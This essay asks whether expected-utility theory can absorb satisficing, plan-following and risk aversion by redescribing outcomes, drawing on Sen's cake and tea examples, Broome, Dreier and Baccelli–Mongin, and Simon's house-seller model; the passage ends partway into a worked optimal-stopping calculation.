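# Can expected-utility maximisation accommodate satisficing, plan-following and risk aversion without becoming empty?

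## The maximising model and the three kinds of apparent counterexample

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It tells an agent who doesn't know how each of her options will turn out to pick the one with the highest expected utility (EU). An option's EU is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Economists use the theory to explain and predict behaviour, such as the demand for insurance, and many philosophers treat it as a large part of practical rationality. Its critics point to sensible people who seem to disobey it because they settle for what is good enough, stick to plans without re-deciding, or give the chance of a bad result more weight than its probability warrants.

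### The formula and a small choice

A decision, as the theory describes it, has options, states and outcomes. Options are the things the agent can do. States are facts outside her control that affect how things go. An outcome is what an option leads to in a given state. If option A leads to outcome O₁ in state S₁, to O₂ in state S₂ and so on, then

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

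where p is the probability of a state and u the utility of an outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She puts the probability of rain at 0.6. If she takes the umbrella, she will stay dry but have to carry it, whatever the weather (utility 5). If she leaves it at home, she will get wet if it rains (utility 0) and walk dry and unburdened if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking it has an expected utility of 0.6·5 + 0.4·5 = 5 and leaving it has 0.6·0 + 0.4·10 = 4, so she should take it.

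Suppose the utilities are instead 4 for dry and burdened, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6·2 + 0.4·8 = 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. The theory therefore needs the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking.

We can measure those gaps with gambles. Suppose someone would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that yields Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the ratios between the gaps stay the same whichever we choose.

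The maximising model does not require people to be selfish. A person can want her money to go to charity more than she wants a good dinner, and her utilities will reflect that.

### The axioms

The holiday method assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. The usual justification starts with conditions on her preferences, called axioms, that do not refer to utility.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes a lifelong resident of Germany who has never compared living in Nebraska with living in Wyoming. This person violates completeness, because having no view is different from judging the two equally good. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. A car buyer violates it if she prefers B to A for its speed, C to B for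 its safety, and A to C for its looks.

Continuity requires that if an option B ranks between a worse option A and a better option C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This implies that however terrible an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people balk at that when the outcome is death and the gain is $10. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out, the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

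Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third option. If someone prefers an apple to a banana, she should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and a coffee to a coin toss between a banana and a coffee. The sure-thing principle extends this idea to cases where the probabilities are not given. It requires that a preference between two options not depend on states in which both have the same outcome. If two plans for a Saturday both end in the same café when it rains, only what happens in dry weather should decide between them, and replacing the café with a cinema in both plans should not change the preference.

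These last two conditions allow the value of an option to be a sum with one term for each outcome and no further term for how the outcomes compare with one another. They have also drawn the most criticism.

### What a representation theorem proves

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof also assumes that only the final probabilities of the prizes matter, not the number of draws it takes to reach them. They took the probabilities as given, but in 1954 Leonard Savage derived both a probability function and a utility function from a longer list of axioms, including the sure-thing principle. If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, they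 fix how likely she takes each state to be and how much she wants each outcome. Both results are representation theorems, which show that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising the expectation of some utility function.

The theorems show only that someone whose preferences obey the axioms can be described as maximising EU. They do not show that anyone's preferences do or should obey the axioms, that the agent calculates anything, or that the numbers correspond to anything in her mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of normative theories, such a theorem is only one premise in the argument that rational people maximise EU. A defender must add that the axioms really are the axioms of rational preference, and that a person who can be represented as having certain utilities and degrees of belief really has them. Critics have attacked both additions.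 Against the second, they point out that an agent who fits the EU description also fits rival descriptions, on which her degrees of belief break the laws of probability and she does not maximise EU.

### Two readings of utility

Thoma separates two families of views about what the number u measures. Constructivists hold that utility is an index built out of preferences, so giving an outcome a utility of 5 only locates it in the pattern of the agent's preferences. Savage presented his theory this way. Realists hold that utility measures how much the agent wants or values a thing, and that this exists independently of choice. Early utilitarians took what utility measures to be pleasure. Modern realists more often take it to be strength of desire, which allows for a person who wants someone else's happiness at her own expense.

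Realists and constructivists judge the walker differently if she leaves her umbrella at home. For a realist, there is a fact about how much she hates getting wet. If 5, 0 and 10 were the right numbers, and rain was as likely as she thought, she made a mistake. A constructivist cannot conclude this so quickly. If she did what she preferred, the numbers may have been wrong, and she minds rain less than an observer supposed. Or her other preferences may determine those numbers, in which case her preferences taken together violate an axiom and no utility function represents them. Either way, for a constructivist, "maximise expected utility" requires only that she act on the preferences she has, and the substantive requirement is that those preferences obey the axioms.

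In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) says that philosophers typically favour a mental reading of utility and economists a behavioural one. Okasha argues that the mental reading is better for describing people, but that normative uses of the theory need the behavioural one. In *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, Thoma (2021) defends the behavioural reading even for explaining choices in everyday terms of belief and desire. The dispute is unresolved, and a defence of EU theory that works on one reading may fail on the other.

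Some economists tie preference even more closely to behaviour, defining it as whatever the agent chooses or would choose. Under this definition, known as "revealed preference", completeness is almost guaranteed, since a person faced with two options will end up with one of them.

### Describing people and judging them

EU theory also has a descriptive and a normative use, and different evidence counts against each. The descriptive theory is that people choose as if they maximised expected utility, so any stable pattern of behaviour that the formula cannot fit is a problem for it, however foolish the behaviour. The normative theory is that people are irrational when they do not choose this way, so a counterexample to it has to be conduct that breaks the rule and still looks reasonable after careful thought. EU theory is known to predict many real choices badly, but this does not settle how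 people should choose.

A norm for judging choices is also different from a procedure for making them. Thoma notes that an action can be rational by the EU standard even if the agent never used the theory to choose it. The standard could be correct and calculating expected utilities still be bad advice, if people are poor at the calculation and do better with simpler rules. So the complaint that nobody multiplies probabilities by utilities when buying a kettle is not by itself an objection to the norm.

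### Good enough, already decided, too risky

A couple selling their house agree that £300,000 will do. In the second week they accept an offer of £305,000 without waiting to see whether anyone would pay more. This is satisficing, choosing an option because it is good enough, whether or not a better one exists. Van Roojen (2009), in *The Plausibility of Satisficing and the Role of Good in Ordinary Thought*, uses the house sale as a familiar example of sensible satisficing, and adds that holding out for more may be just as reasonable. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s as a way to economise on searching, and the philosopher Michael Slote took it up in 1984. *We Are Optimizers* takes from Slote a version in which the optimiser selects the best possible price and the satisficer stops searching once a price is good enough. Slote also made a bolder claim, that a rational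 person may turn down something better even when she knows it is available.

Plan-following seems to conflict with EU theory in a different way. Suppose a student decides at breakfast to spend the afternoon in the library. At two o'clock she goes, past a café where her friends are sitting, without asking herself again whether the library is the best use of the afternoon. She would reconsider if something serious happened, such as her mother calling from a hospital, but otherwise she treats the question as closed. The philosopher Michael Bratman made this habit central to his account of intention in 1987. On his account, people treat their earlier decisions as fixed points in their later thinking, and revise them only for good reason. EU theory evaluates each option only by what it may now lead to, so the student's decision at breakfast does not seem to enter the calculation.

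Many people are averse to financial risk. They would refuse an even chance of winning or losing £5,000, which has an average monetary result of zero, and would still refuse if the prize rose a little. Many of them also insure their houses. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, explains that EU theory allows caution about money because the utility of money need not rise in proportion to the amount. But the theory does require neutrality about utility, so a gamble with an expected utility of x must be exactly as good as a certain outcome with a utility of x. The difficult case for the theory is someone who has already counted how bad each loss would be, and then gives the bad outcomes extra weight because they are bad. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2013 that such a person can be perfectly rational.

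### What a defender can reply

Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) discuss these cases together in *Practical Reason*, their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and ask whether the maximising model can accommodate them. They report that the model's defenders, including Philip Pettit in 1984, contend that it is flexible enough to accommodate all three kinds of alleged counterexample. If it is not, there may be grounds for doubting that maximising is a basic norm of practical reason at all.

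Part of the model's appeal, on their account, is that it lets us criticise what people do without saying which goals are worth having. An agent's desire for leisure may have to give way to her career because the career matters more to her. The model generalises this thought into a requirement based on all her preferences. If reasonable people violate that requirement when they sell houses, keep to plans and turn down bets, its authority either has limits or must come from another source.

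A defender can absorb one of these cases by representing the conduct as EU maximisation while still counting it as rational. Perhaps the couple find viewings tiresome and expect little from waiting, so £305,000 now is their best option. Perhaps the student would lose more by reopening every decision than she could gain from the café. Perhaps another £5,000 would add less to the gambler's life than losing £5,000 would take away. On the constructivist reading, the defender needs only a set of preferences that obeys the axioms under some suitable description of the outcomes. A realist must also believe that the couple really do dislike viewings that much. If a defender could absorb any conduct, the worry would instead be that the theory no longer rules anything out.

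Alternatively, the defender can call the conduct irrational, as Savage did with his own. When he found that his choices in a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais violated his theory, he concluded that he had made an error and changed them.

The defender can instead concede that the conduct is rational and does not maximise expected utility. A small concession would be to limit the theory's scope, as in the possible reply, mentioned by Stefánsson, that the theory was only meant for people and situations in which attitudes to risk itself play no part. A larger concession would be to replace the EU rule with one that permits what the EU rule forbids.

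A defender of the theory can reply differently to each counterexample. One could explain the student's afternoon as maximising, call the seller who knowingly refuses a better price irrational, and concede that risk aversion is a real counterexample. The choice of reply also depends on what the defender uses the theory for. Calling house sellers irrational doesn't help an economist predict what they will do, since they will go on selling their houses in the same way.

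## What content is, and how redescribing outcomes can remove it

A theory's content is what it rules out. Its empirical content is the behaviour it implies will not occur, and its normative content is the behaviour it implies is irrational. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Her preferences refute any theory that predicts nobody has such preferences, but not a theory that implies only that they are irrational.

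Axioms make a theory's content easier to see. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, point out that restating a decision rule as an equivalent set of axioms doesn't change its content. If 78% of the people in a survey choose as utility maximisers would, the same 78% satisfy the axioms. But it is easier to picture someone breaking transitivity than failing to "maximise utility".

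With three drinks and a definite preference in each pair, eight patterns are possible. Transitivity excludes the two that form a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. With four drinks, it allows only 24 of 64 patterns. These counts assume that tea is the same outcome whether the alternative is coffee or juice. If each drink counts as a different outcome in each pair, no pattern contains a cycle, so transitivity excludes none of them. Redescription means describing outcomes more finely so that choices no longer break an axiom.

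### An "ought" that nobody can break

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that if we read people's preferences off their behaviour alone, we can interpret virtually anything a person does as an attempt to maximise expected utility. A norm of maximising expected utility would then exclude virtually nothing, and they object that an "ought" that is impossible to violate is not really an "ought". They take this premise from the philosopher Douglas Lavin's 2004 paper *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*.

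Two examples from Fix's *The Error Condition* show the appeal of the premise. If a fruit falls faster than someone's formulation of the law of gravity allows, the formulation is false. A driver who keeps to the left on Route 66 breaks American traffic law but does not make it false. We can use traffic law to guide and criticise drivers because it is possible to drive wrongly.

The premise is less obvious once we ask who must be able to go wrong. Transitivity still seems to apply to a woman who has trained herself so well that she never has circular preferences and no longer could. Lavin uses the possibility of such perfect rationality to reject the view that a principle binds an agent only if she herself could violate it through a practical error. Lavin accepts the weaker condition that some kind of action must violate the principle, whether or not the agent is able to do it.

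Fix thinks Lavin gives up too much. On Fix's account, error can happen to anyone who exercises a capacity, as tripping can happen to anyone who walks. Even someone who has perfected a skill can fail when outside forces interfere, so perfection and the possibility of error are compatible.

We can leave this dispute open for expected-utility theory. Transitivity passes Lavin's weaker test, because circular preferences would violate it. A version of the theory fails even that test if it implies that every possible pattern of choice maximises expected utility. A defender could still call such a theory true as a description of what it is to act for a goal, but she could not use it to criticise anyone, including the couple who sold their house for £305,000.

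Wallace and Kiesewetter hold that the norm gets its content from the axioms, which a person can violate even while she strives to satisfy her strongest desires. The axioms provide that content only if something limits how finely we may describe the outcomes.

### A utility function that fits anything

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, invents an investor called Herb whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, but he likes it when the alternative is Renault. If "owning Fiat shares" is one outcome wherever it appears, his utilities would have to satisfy

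u(Fiat) > u(Renault) > u(Volkswagen) > u(Fiat)

and no numbers do. The theory excludes Herb.

If the outcome includes the menu from which the agent chose, we can assign utility 1 to whatever he takes and 0 to whatever he leaves.

| Menu | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat or Renault | Fiat, when the alternative was Renault | Renault, when the alternative was Fiat |
| Renault or Volkswagen | Renault, when the alternative was Volkswagen | Volkswagen, when the alternative was Renault |
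| Volkswagen or Fiat | Volkswagen, when the alternative was Fiat | Fiat, when the alternative was Volkswagen |

The table contains six different outcomes, none of which appears twice, and Herb takes the better one every time.

The same trick works for any behaviour. If Herb takes Fiat on Monday and Renault on Tuesday from the same menu, we add the date to the outcomes, or the whole history of the world up to the moment of choice. Risk makes no difference either. Every outcome of the option he chose has utility 1, so its expected utility is

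p(S₁)·1 + p(S₂)·1 + … + p(Sₘ)·1 = 1

whatever the probabilities are, and every option he rejected scores 0. All eight patterns of preference over three options now count as maximising, and so do all 64 over four.

A defender can make Herb's preferences consistent with less redescription than this. Filipović splits only the Fiat shares into two outcomes, and ranks "Fiat next to Renault" first, then Renault, then Volkswagen, then "Fiat next to Volkswagen". The same method turns any cycle of three preferences into a consistent ranking.

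With fixed outcomes, the theory also rules out some patterns of choice between gambles. Suppose the traveller who was indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam also prefers an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam to Bangkok for certain. No utility function fits her, because Bangkok's utility would have to be both 0.75 and less than 0.5. But one can fit her if "Cardiff after a 1/2 chance" is a different and more exciting outcome than "Cardiff after a 3/4 chance".

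How much damage redescribing outcomes does depends on what utility is. On the realist reading, if Herb wants only a high return, the numbers in the table are false of him, and he is failing to maximise even though a formula fits his choices. The realist then needs evidence of Herb's desires beyond the choices she is judging. A constructivist cannot appeal to desires behind his preferences, so any limit she sets must be on the outcomes themselves.

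### Sen's cake and tea

If we banned redescription and treated Fiat shares simply as Fiat shares, some reasonable people would break very basic axioms. The economist Amartya Sen gave two examples in 1993, which Baccelli and Mongin (2021) use as a test case in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*

A guest chooses first from a plate with a small, a medium and a large slice of cake, and takes the medium one. On another occasion the plate holds only a small and a medium slice, and she takes the small one. She likes cake, but she thinks it's rude to take the biggest slice.

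In the other example, a woman would rather accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea than stay away. The acquaintance then offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, and she decides to stay away.

Both people violate the contraction condition, which Sen called property α. Under this condition, someone who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. The guest chose the medium slice from three, so she should choose it again when the large slice is gone. The invited woman chose to stay away when the alternatives were tea and cocaine, so she should also stay away when the only alternative is tea.

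Property α is more basic than transitivity. If someone chooses an item that nothing else on the menu beats, nothing will beat it after other items are removed. Someone who violates α is therefore not maximising any fixed pairwise ranking, whether transitive or circular. Sen wanted to show that purely formal conditions on choice cannot tell us everything about rationality, because the menu can change what a choice means. He did not conclude that his guest was irrational.

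A defender of the axioms can redescribe the outcomes in both examples. The guest's options from the small plate become "the small slice for me and the medium slice for the other person" and the reverse. On the full plate, they include "the medium slice for me and the small or large slice for the other person". In the tea example, "going for tea when tea is the only offer" becomes a different outcome from "going for tea when tea and cocaine are on offer". The shorter menu is then no longer part of the longer one, so α does not apply to the choices and holds vacuously.

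Baccelli and Mongin also mention a more drastic redescription, which labels the slices only by rank. The small plate then holds the largest and the next-to-largest slice, and the full plate holds the largest, the next-to-largest and the smallest. They say that these menus, too, are impossible to compare. That seems wrong, because every label on the shorter menu is also on the longer one. The guest takes the next-to-largest slice both times, as α requires. This redescription treats the medium slice on the full plate and the small slice on the small plate as the same outcome, so α still rules out some choices, such as taking the next-to-largest slice from three and the largest from two. But it ignores how big the slices are, so it cannot represent a guest who weighs her manners against her appetite.

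Baccelli and Mongin note that defenders of redescription seem never to have considered merging outcomes instead of splitting them. Early decision theorists saw the danger in splitting. Discussing Allais's puzzle in 1968, Howard Raiffa complained that the flexibility to split outcomes "has been bought at a price: no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky wrote that, without constraints, one can always interpret the consequences so that the axioms hold, which makes the theory "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

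### Rules for telling outcomes apart

Philosophers have tried to find a rule, called a principle of individuation, that allows the guest's redescription but forbids Herb's. Baccelli and Mongin discuss three such principles, following Buchak's classification.

John Broome proposed in 1991 that two outcomes count as different exactly when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, retold by Filipović, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, like Herb's. Broome's principle lets us treat staying home as a coward and staying home without cowardice as different outcomes, because cowardice makes an outcome worse and it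 is rational to want to avoid it. Maurice's ranking, from best to worst, is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice. The principle doesn't remove Herb's cycle if nothing about having a Volkswagen on the menu makes Fiat shares worse.

Broome's principle gives transitivity its content back, but to apply it we first have to judge which preferences are reasonable, and no consistency axiom can settle that. Anyone who valued EU theory for not judging people's goals therefore loses that advantage. Broome intended this result, since he was arguing against the Humean view that no preference is irrational in itself and that rationality requires only consistency.

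The judgements also get difficult quickly. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and he thinks it silly to refuse the mountains and then watch them on television. If feeling silly justifies a preference, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat next to Volkswagen does not. If it doesn't, Maurice may well ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

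Baccelli and Mongin find the word "rational" in the principle ambiguous. In a thin sense, the guest's choices are rational if they are consistent once we assume she is polite. To judge whether they are rational in a thick sense, we would have to ask whether politeness was appropriate at that table, and perhaps what justifies politeness as an institution. Most decision theorists use only the thin sense.

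James Dreier pointed out another problem in 1996. Suppose the guest took the smaller slice absent-mindedly. Politeness would have justified her choice, but it was not her reason, and a reason that someone else could have had does not make her rational. Dreier therefore distinguishes outcomes by the agent's actual preferences. In Buchak's statement of his principle, outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other.

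An observer has to establish both that the agent notices the difference between two outcomes and that she ranks them as the observer supposes, and this is difficult. A guest, for example, may know what manners require and not care. Dreier suggests asking the agent. Baccelli and Mongin accept that this would work with cake and tea, but they doubt that people could give useful answers about the more complicated outcomes that theorists construct for choices between gambles.

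Dreier also answers the charge of emptiness. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "home, when the only alternative is Rome", because Rome is not the only alternative once mountaineering is available. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would like that better than mountaineering. Dreier calls this a non-practical preference. Transitivity requires Maurice to prefer staying at home without the cowardice, so if he doesn't, he is irrational even with the outcomes redescribed.

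So Dreier's version does rule out a set of preferences, but one that no choice could directly reveal. This leaves the theory some normative content but is of very little use to an economist who wants to predict behaviour. The normative content is also limited because, as Filipović observes, Herb can easily supply the extra preferences. If he prefers "Fiat next to Renault" to both Volkswagen and "Fiat next to Volkswagen", he passes as rational although his actual choices still form a cycle.

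Philip Pettit's principle, as Buchak extracts it from a 1991 essay, separates outcomes if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid. This sounds stricter than Dreier's principle, because properties such as cowardice or rudeness can occur in many different choices. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it adds anything, since the properties people want or dislike are their reasons for their preferences, and an observer should distinguish the same outcomes under either principle. Pettit's principle also does not obviously stop us from redescribing Herb's outcomes, because he dislikes the property of being offered next to Volkswagen. We might ban properties that refer only to the other options available, but Filipović then supposes that Herb believes Italian companies do worse than German ones because of the Second World War, and that he cares about this only when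 he compares the two.

If they had to choose, Baccelli and Mongin would prefer Dreier's principle to Broome's. They would use Broome's as a substitute when asking the agent is impractical and her reason is as clear as in the tea case.

Filipović thinks the search for a rule about when outcomes differ is hopeless. If the agent's own concerns decide what counts as a different outcome, almost any circular preferences can be redescribed as non-circular, because someone who has them usually has some reason for ranking the same thing high in one comparison and low in another. If something other than her concerns decides, the theory needs a further account of which concerns are legitimate.

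Mamou (2017), in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, offers the Humean a defence. On this view, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent, so some other theory must settle whether the description is legitimate. Filipović replies that Herb's menu is relevant to Herb. He therefore still counts as rational unless the other theory rules that the menu is irrelevant, in which case the constraint on his preferences comes from that theory rather than from decision theory.

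Redescription also interferes with a well-known argument for transitivity, the money pump, in which a trader could exploit anyone whose preferences are intransitive. Maurice, at home, would pay a little to go mountaineering instead, a little more to swap the mountains for Rome, and a little more again to swap Rome for home. He would then be back where he began, with less money. The argument treats "home" as one commodity that he gives up and gets back. On the fine description his preferences are transitive, but the trader can still take all his money. Broome thinks the trader cheats, because offering the mountains again makes it cowardly to stay at home, when before it was blameless. He compares this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader knows nothing Maurice doesn't, and that if transitivity is meant to protect people from exploitation,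 it should protect them from these trades.

Filipović prefers to describe outcomes coarsely, so that staying home counts as the same outcome whatever the alternative was, and to accept that transitivity is not required in every domain. Transitivity then keeps its content where it applies. But we still have to explain where it applies and why Maurice is exempt and Herb is not, which requires much the same judgement about good reasons as Broome's principle did.

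### Does the redescription lead anywhere?

Baccelli and Mongin think that even a good principle of individuation would leave redescriptions with three faults.

One objection to redescribing outcomes is that the new descriptions can be incomplete. Defenders of expected-utility maximisation often add a feeling such as regret to the one outcome that causes trouble and forget that the agent would feel it in other outcomes too. This objection applies to the usual treatment of Allais's puzzle but not to Sen's cases.

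Another problem is that the axioms survive only vacuously. Once the redescription has separated the guest's two menus, α permits her choices, but it would equally have permitted the opposite ones. Baccelli and Mongin argue that if α is a central norm of rational choice and the guest is a model of rational choice, then α, suitably reformulated, ought to require the second choice given the first. They compare the vacuous defence to dismissing a failed experiment because the conditions were not quite right, which may be correct but leaves the result unexplained.

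Baccelli and Mongin also complain that redescriptions are disconnected from the rest of decision theory. Theorists have already built formal models of choice under social norms, of regret and of disappointment, and someone who appeals to politeness or regret should say how her redescription relates to them. Baccelli and Mongin therefore propose a test called theoretical expansion, which involves developing the redescription with the tools of decision theory and checking whether it still reconciles the choice with the axioms.

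For the cake, Baccelli and Mongin use a model that Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura published in 2009, which adds a list of what the social norm forbids on each menu. The norm forbids the large slice on the full plate, leaving the small and medium ones, and forbids the medium slice on the small plate, leaving only the small one. Baccelli and Mongin then restate α in terms of what is permitted. If everything permitted on one menu is also permitted on a second, and someone chooses an item from those permitted on the second, she must also choose it from the first, provided it is permitted there. The guest took the medium slice from the full plate, but it is forbidden on the small plate, so the restated condition doesn't constrain her choice there and she again satisfies it only vacuously.

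The restated condition still rules out some choices, though. Suppose a plate holds slices of four sizes, and a polite guest with a modest appetite takes the second smallest. We then remove the second largest. Everything permitted on the new plate was permitted on the old one, and her slice is still permitted, so the condition requires her to take it again. If she switches to the smallest slice, she violates it. The condition therefore has content even though it is vacuous in the case that prompted it, unlike the table in which Herb maximised by definition.

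For the tea example, Baccelli and Mongin turn to a 2001 paper by Bossert, which treats it as a case of uncertainty. When the woman receives the first invitation, she does not know whether people take cocaine at her acquaintance's house, so "going for tea" could lead to either of two outcomes. She learns which from the offer of cocaine. Bossert can then represent her choices with a single ordering. Baccelli and Mongin find this elegant and well connected to the rest of the theory, but they judge that α holds vacuously here too, because the uncertain invitation in the first menu is not in the second.

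That verdict seems harsh. Suppose that tea in an ordinary house has utility 10 for her, staying away 6, and tea in a house with cocaine 0. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the house has cocaine, going has an expected utility of 0.95·10 + 0.05·0 = 9.5, so she goes. After the offer she is certain that it does, so going is worth 0 and she stays away. Only her probabilities have changed, not her utilities. The explanation also implies that if a neighbour had told her about the cocaine beforehand, and she had believed it, she would have stayed away even when the acquaintance mentioned only tea, so it is wrong if she would still have gone.

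Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription passes their test imperfectly in Sen's cases and fails it in Allais's. They find that it comes close to passing in Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about unknown probabilities, mainly because theorists there redescribed more than the outcomes. They see no easy way out of the paradoxes and think one must eventually defend either the axiom or the people who violate it.

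### Expected utility as a framework

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks that much of this dispute is verbal. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they need a utility function over material goods, and people who care about manners or fairness make this harder. Philosophers, he says, mostly want a general account of how to promote one's goals given one's information, whatever the goals are. Utility then has to reflect everything the agent ultimately cares about, and outcomes have to include all of it. On this view, mentioning rudeness or cocaine completes a description that gave only cake sizes, rather than "redescribing" the outcome.

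Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can fit the philosophers' model, a consequence that alarmed Tversky. For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way, and she would promote her goal very well by doing so.

Schwarz also rejects Broome's principle. Imagine someone who prefers one outcome to another when rationality requires her to be indifferent. She would pay to get the one she prefers. Under Broome's principle, the two are one outcome with one utility, so by paying she fails to maximise expected utility. Schwarz finds this an unhelpful description of someone who is acting exactly in line with her desires. He thinks it is better to say that she maximises expected utility but has an irrational desire.

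Schwarz's reply distinguishes wanting the wrong thing from choosing badly given what one wants, a distinction that Broome's principle doesn't make. It also means that people can fail to maximise, provided there is a fact about what they want. Someone who wants the bus that gets her home soonest, knows which one it is, and boards another is not maximising, however finely we describe the buses. But if the only evidence of her goals is that she boarded the other bus, we can always give her the goal of boarding it. So the reply protects the norm for realists about what people want, but constructivists are still left with the trivial construction.

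Frameworks can be useful without predicting anything. Gilboa and colleagues (2019) describe how leading economists, including Paul Samuelson and Harry Markowitz, debated between 1948 and 1951 whether to adopt expected utility as their standard model of choice under risk. They could not yet compare the theories that economists would later build with it, and the axioms, which Savage urged on them in letters, helped persuade them. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that axioms are most useful for general frameworks. Still, an axiom that every conceivable choice satisfied would give no one a reason to prefer one framework to another.

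Schwarz suggests that anyone who wants predictions should keep the expected-utility rule and put constraints on the utility function. He cites Richard Pettigrew, who showed in 2015 how to restate Buchak's theory of risk in this way. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, criticised the use of redescription in a book by Richard Bradley. Schwarz reports their view that using redescription to build models of regret would be "utterly unpractical", and allows that they may be right.

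In the cake example, suppose the slices weigh 100, 150 and 200 grams, and the guest's utility is the weight of her slice in grams, minus a fixed penalty for rudeness if she takes the largest on the plate. She left the 200-gram slice and took the 150-gram one, so the penalty must be more than 50. When only the two smaller slices are left, the 150-gram slice is the largest, so its utility is less than 150 − 50 = 100, which is the utility of the 100-gram slice. She must therefore take the 100-gram slice. Her second choice follows from her first, which is the kind of inference Baccelli and Mongin asked for and did not get from α.

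This derivation depends entirely on the assumptions that each gram counts equally and that the penalty stays the same, and they could easily be false. They imply that she will also leave the 160-gram slice when the only other slice weighs 120 grams, and that she will take the largest slice once it is big enough to outweigh the penalty. If she never takes the largest slice, however big it is, the defender has to give up the fixed penalty. He can always find another utility function that fits, but each time he does this without accepting a new constraint, he explains less about why she chose as she did.

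## Satisficing as a rule for ending a search

A defender of expected-utility maximisation can explain the couple who sold their house for £305,000 more easily than the guest with the cake. He says the couple sold when they did because waiting longer would have cost them more than it was likely to bring in. An observer can often estimate the cost of waiting without relying on when they sold.

### Simon's seller and the maximiser

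Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), also used a house sale to explain satisficing. His seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon calls such a boundary an aspiration level. Once she has set it, she proceeds like this:

1. She looks at the first offer and asks only whether it reaches $15,000.
2. If it does, she accepts it and stops looking.
3. If it doesn't, she turns it down, waits for the next offer and asks the same question again.

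A maximiser who could collect all the offers would value each one and take the highest. She would have to see every offer before choosing, but the satisficer may stop after the first.

The satisficer's rule also has to cover searches in which nothing is good enough. In the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing*, the economist Mark Dean (2017) describes a car buyer who searches the whole lot, finds no car that meets his requirements, and goes back for the best one he saw.

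Simon expected readers to object that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be satisfactory, but any rational person would rather have $25,000. One of his answers is that the seller may have to accept or reject each offer before she sees the next, so she never has the two prices in front of her together. (Whether she may take the lower one when she does is a separate question.)

The aspiration level can also change. In *Simon's bounded rationality*, their review of Simon's paper, Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) explain that a run of low bids may lead the seller to lower her acceptable price, while several bids just under it may lead her to raise it.

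Satisficing can save a lot of work. For two positions from the middle of a chess game, Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could go in about 10²⁴ ways. A player who looks only for a line that leads to a clearly won position could get by with examining fewer than 100 of them. Simon adds that someone who searches this way doesn't need to estimate what it would take to get more information.

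### The price at which a maximiser stops

The defender's maximiser does need that estimate. Suppose offers for a house are equally likely to fall anywhere between £100,000 and £200,000, each further offer costs the seller £2,000 in advertising and lost time, and she wants as much money as possible after costs. Her best offer so far is x. The next offer will beat it with probability (200,000 − x)/100,000, and if it does, it will beat it by (200,000 − x)/2 on average. Her expected gain from one more offer is the product of the two:

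(200,000 − x)² / 200,000

She should keep searching as long as the expected gain from another offer is more than the £2,000 it costs. The expected gain is exactly £2,000 when x is £180,000, because she then has a 1 in 5 chance of improving her price by an average of £10,000. So she should accept any offer of £180,000 or more. If each offer costs £8,000 instead, the threshold drops to £160,000, where she has a 2 in 5 chance of gaining an average of £20,000.

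We can check the first answer by comparing it with other thresholds, at a cost of £2,000 for every offer including the first.

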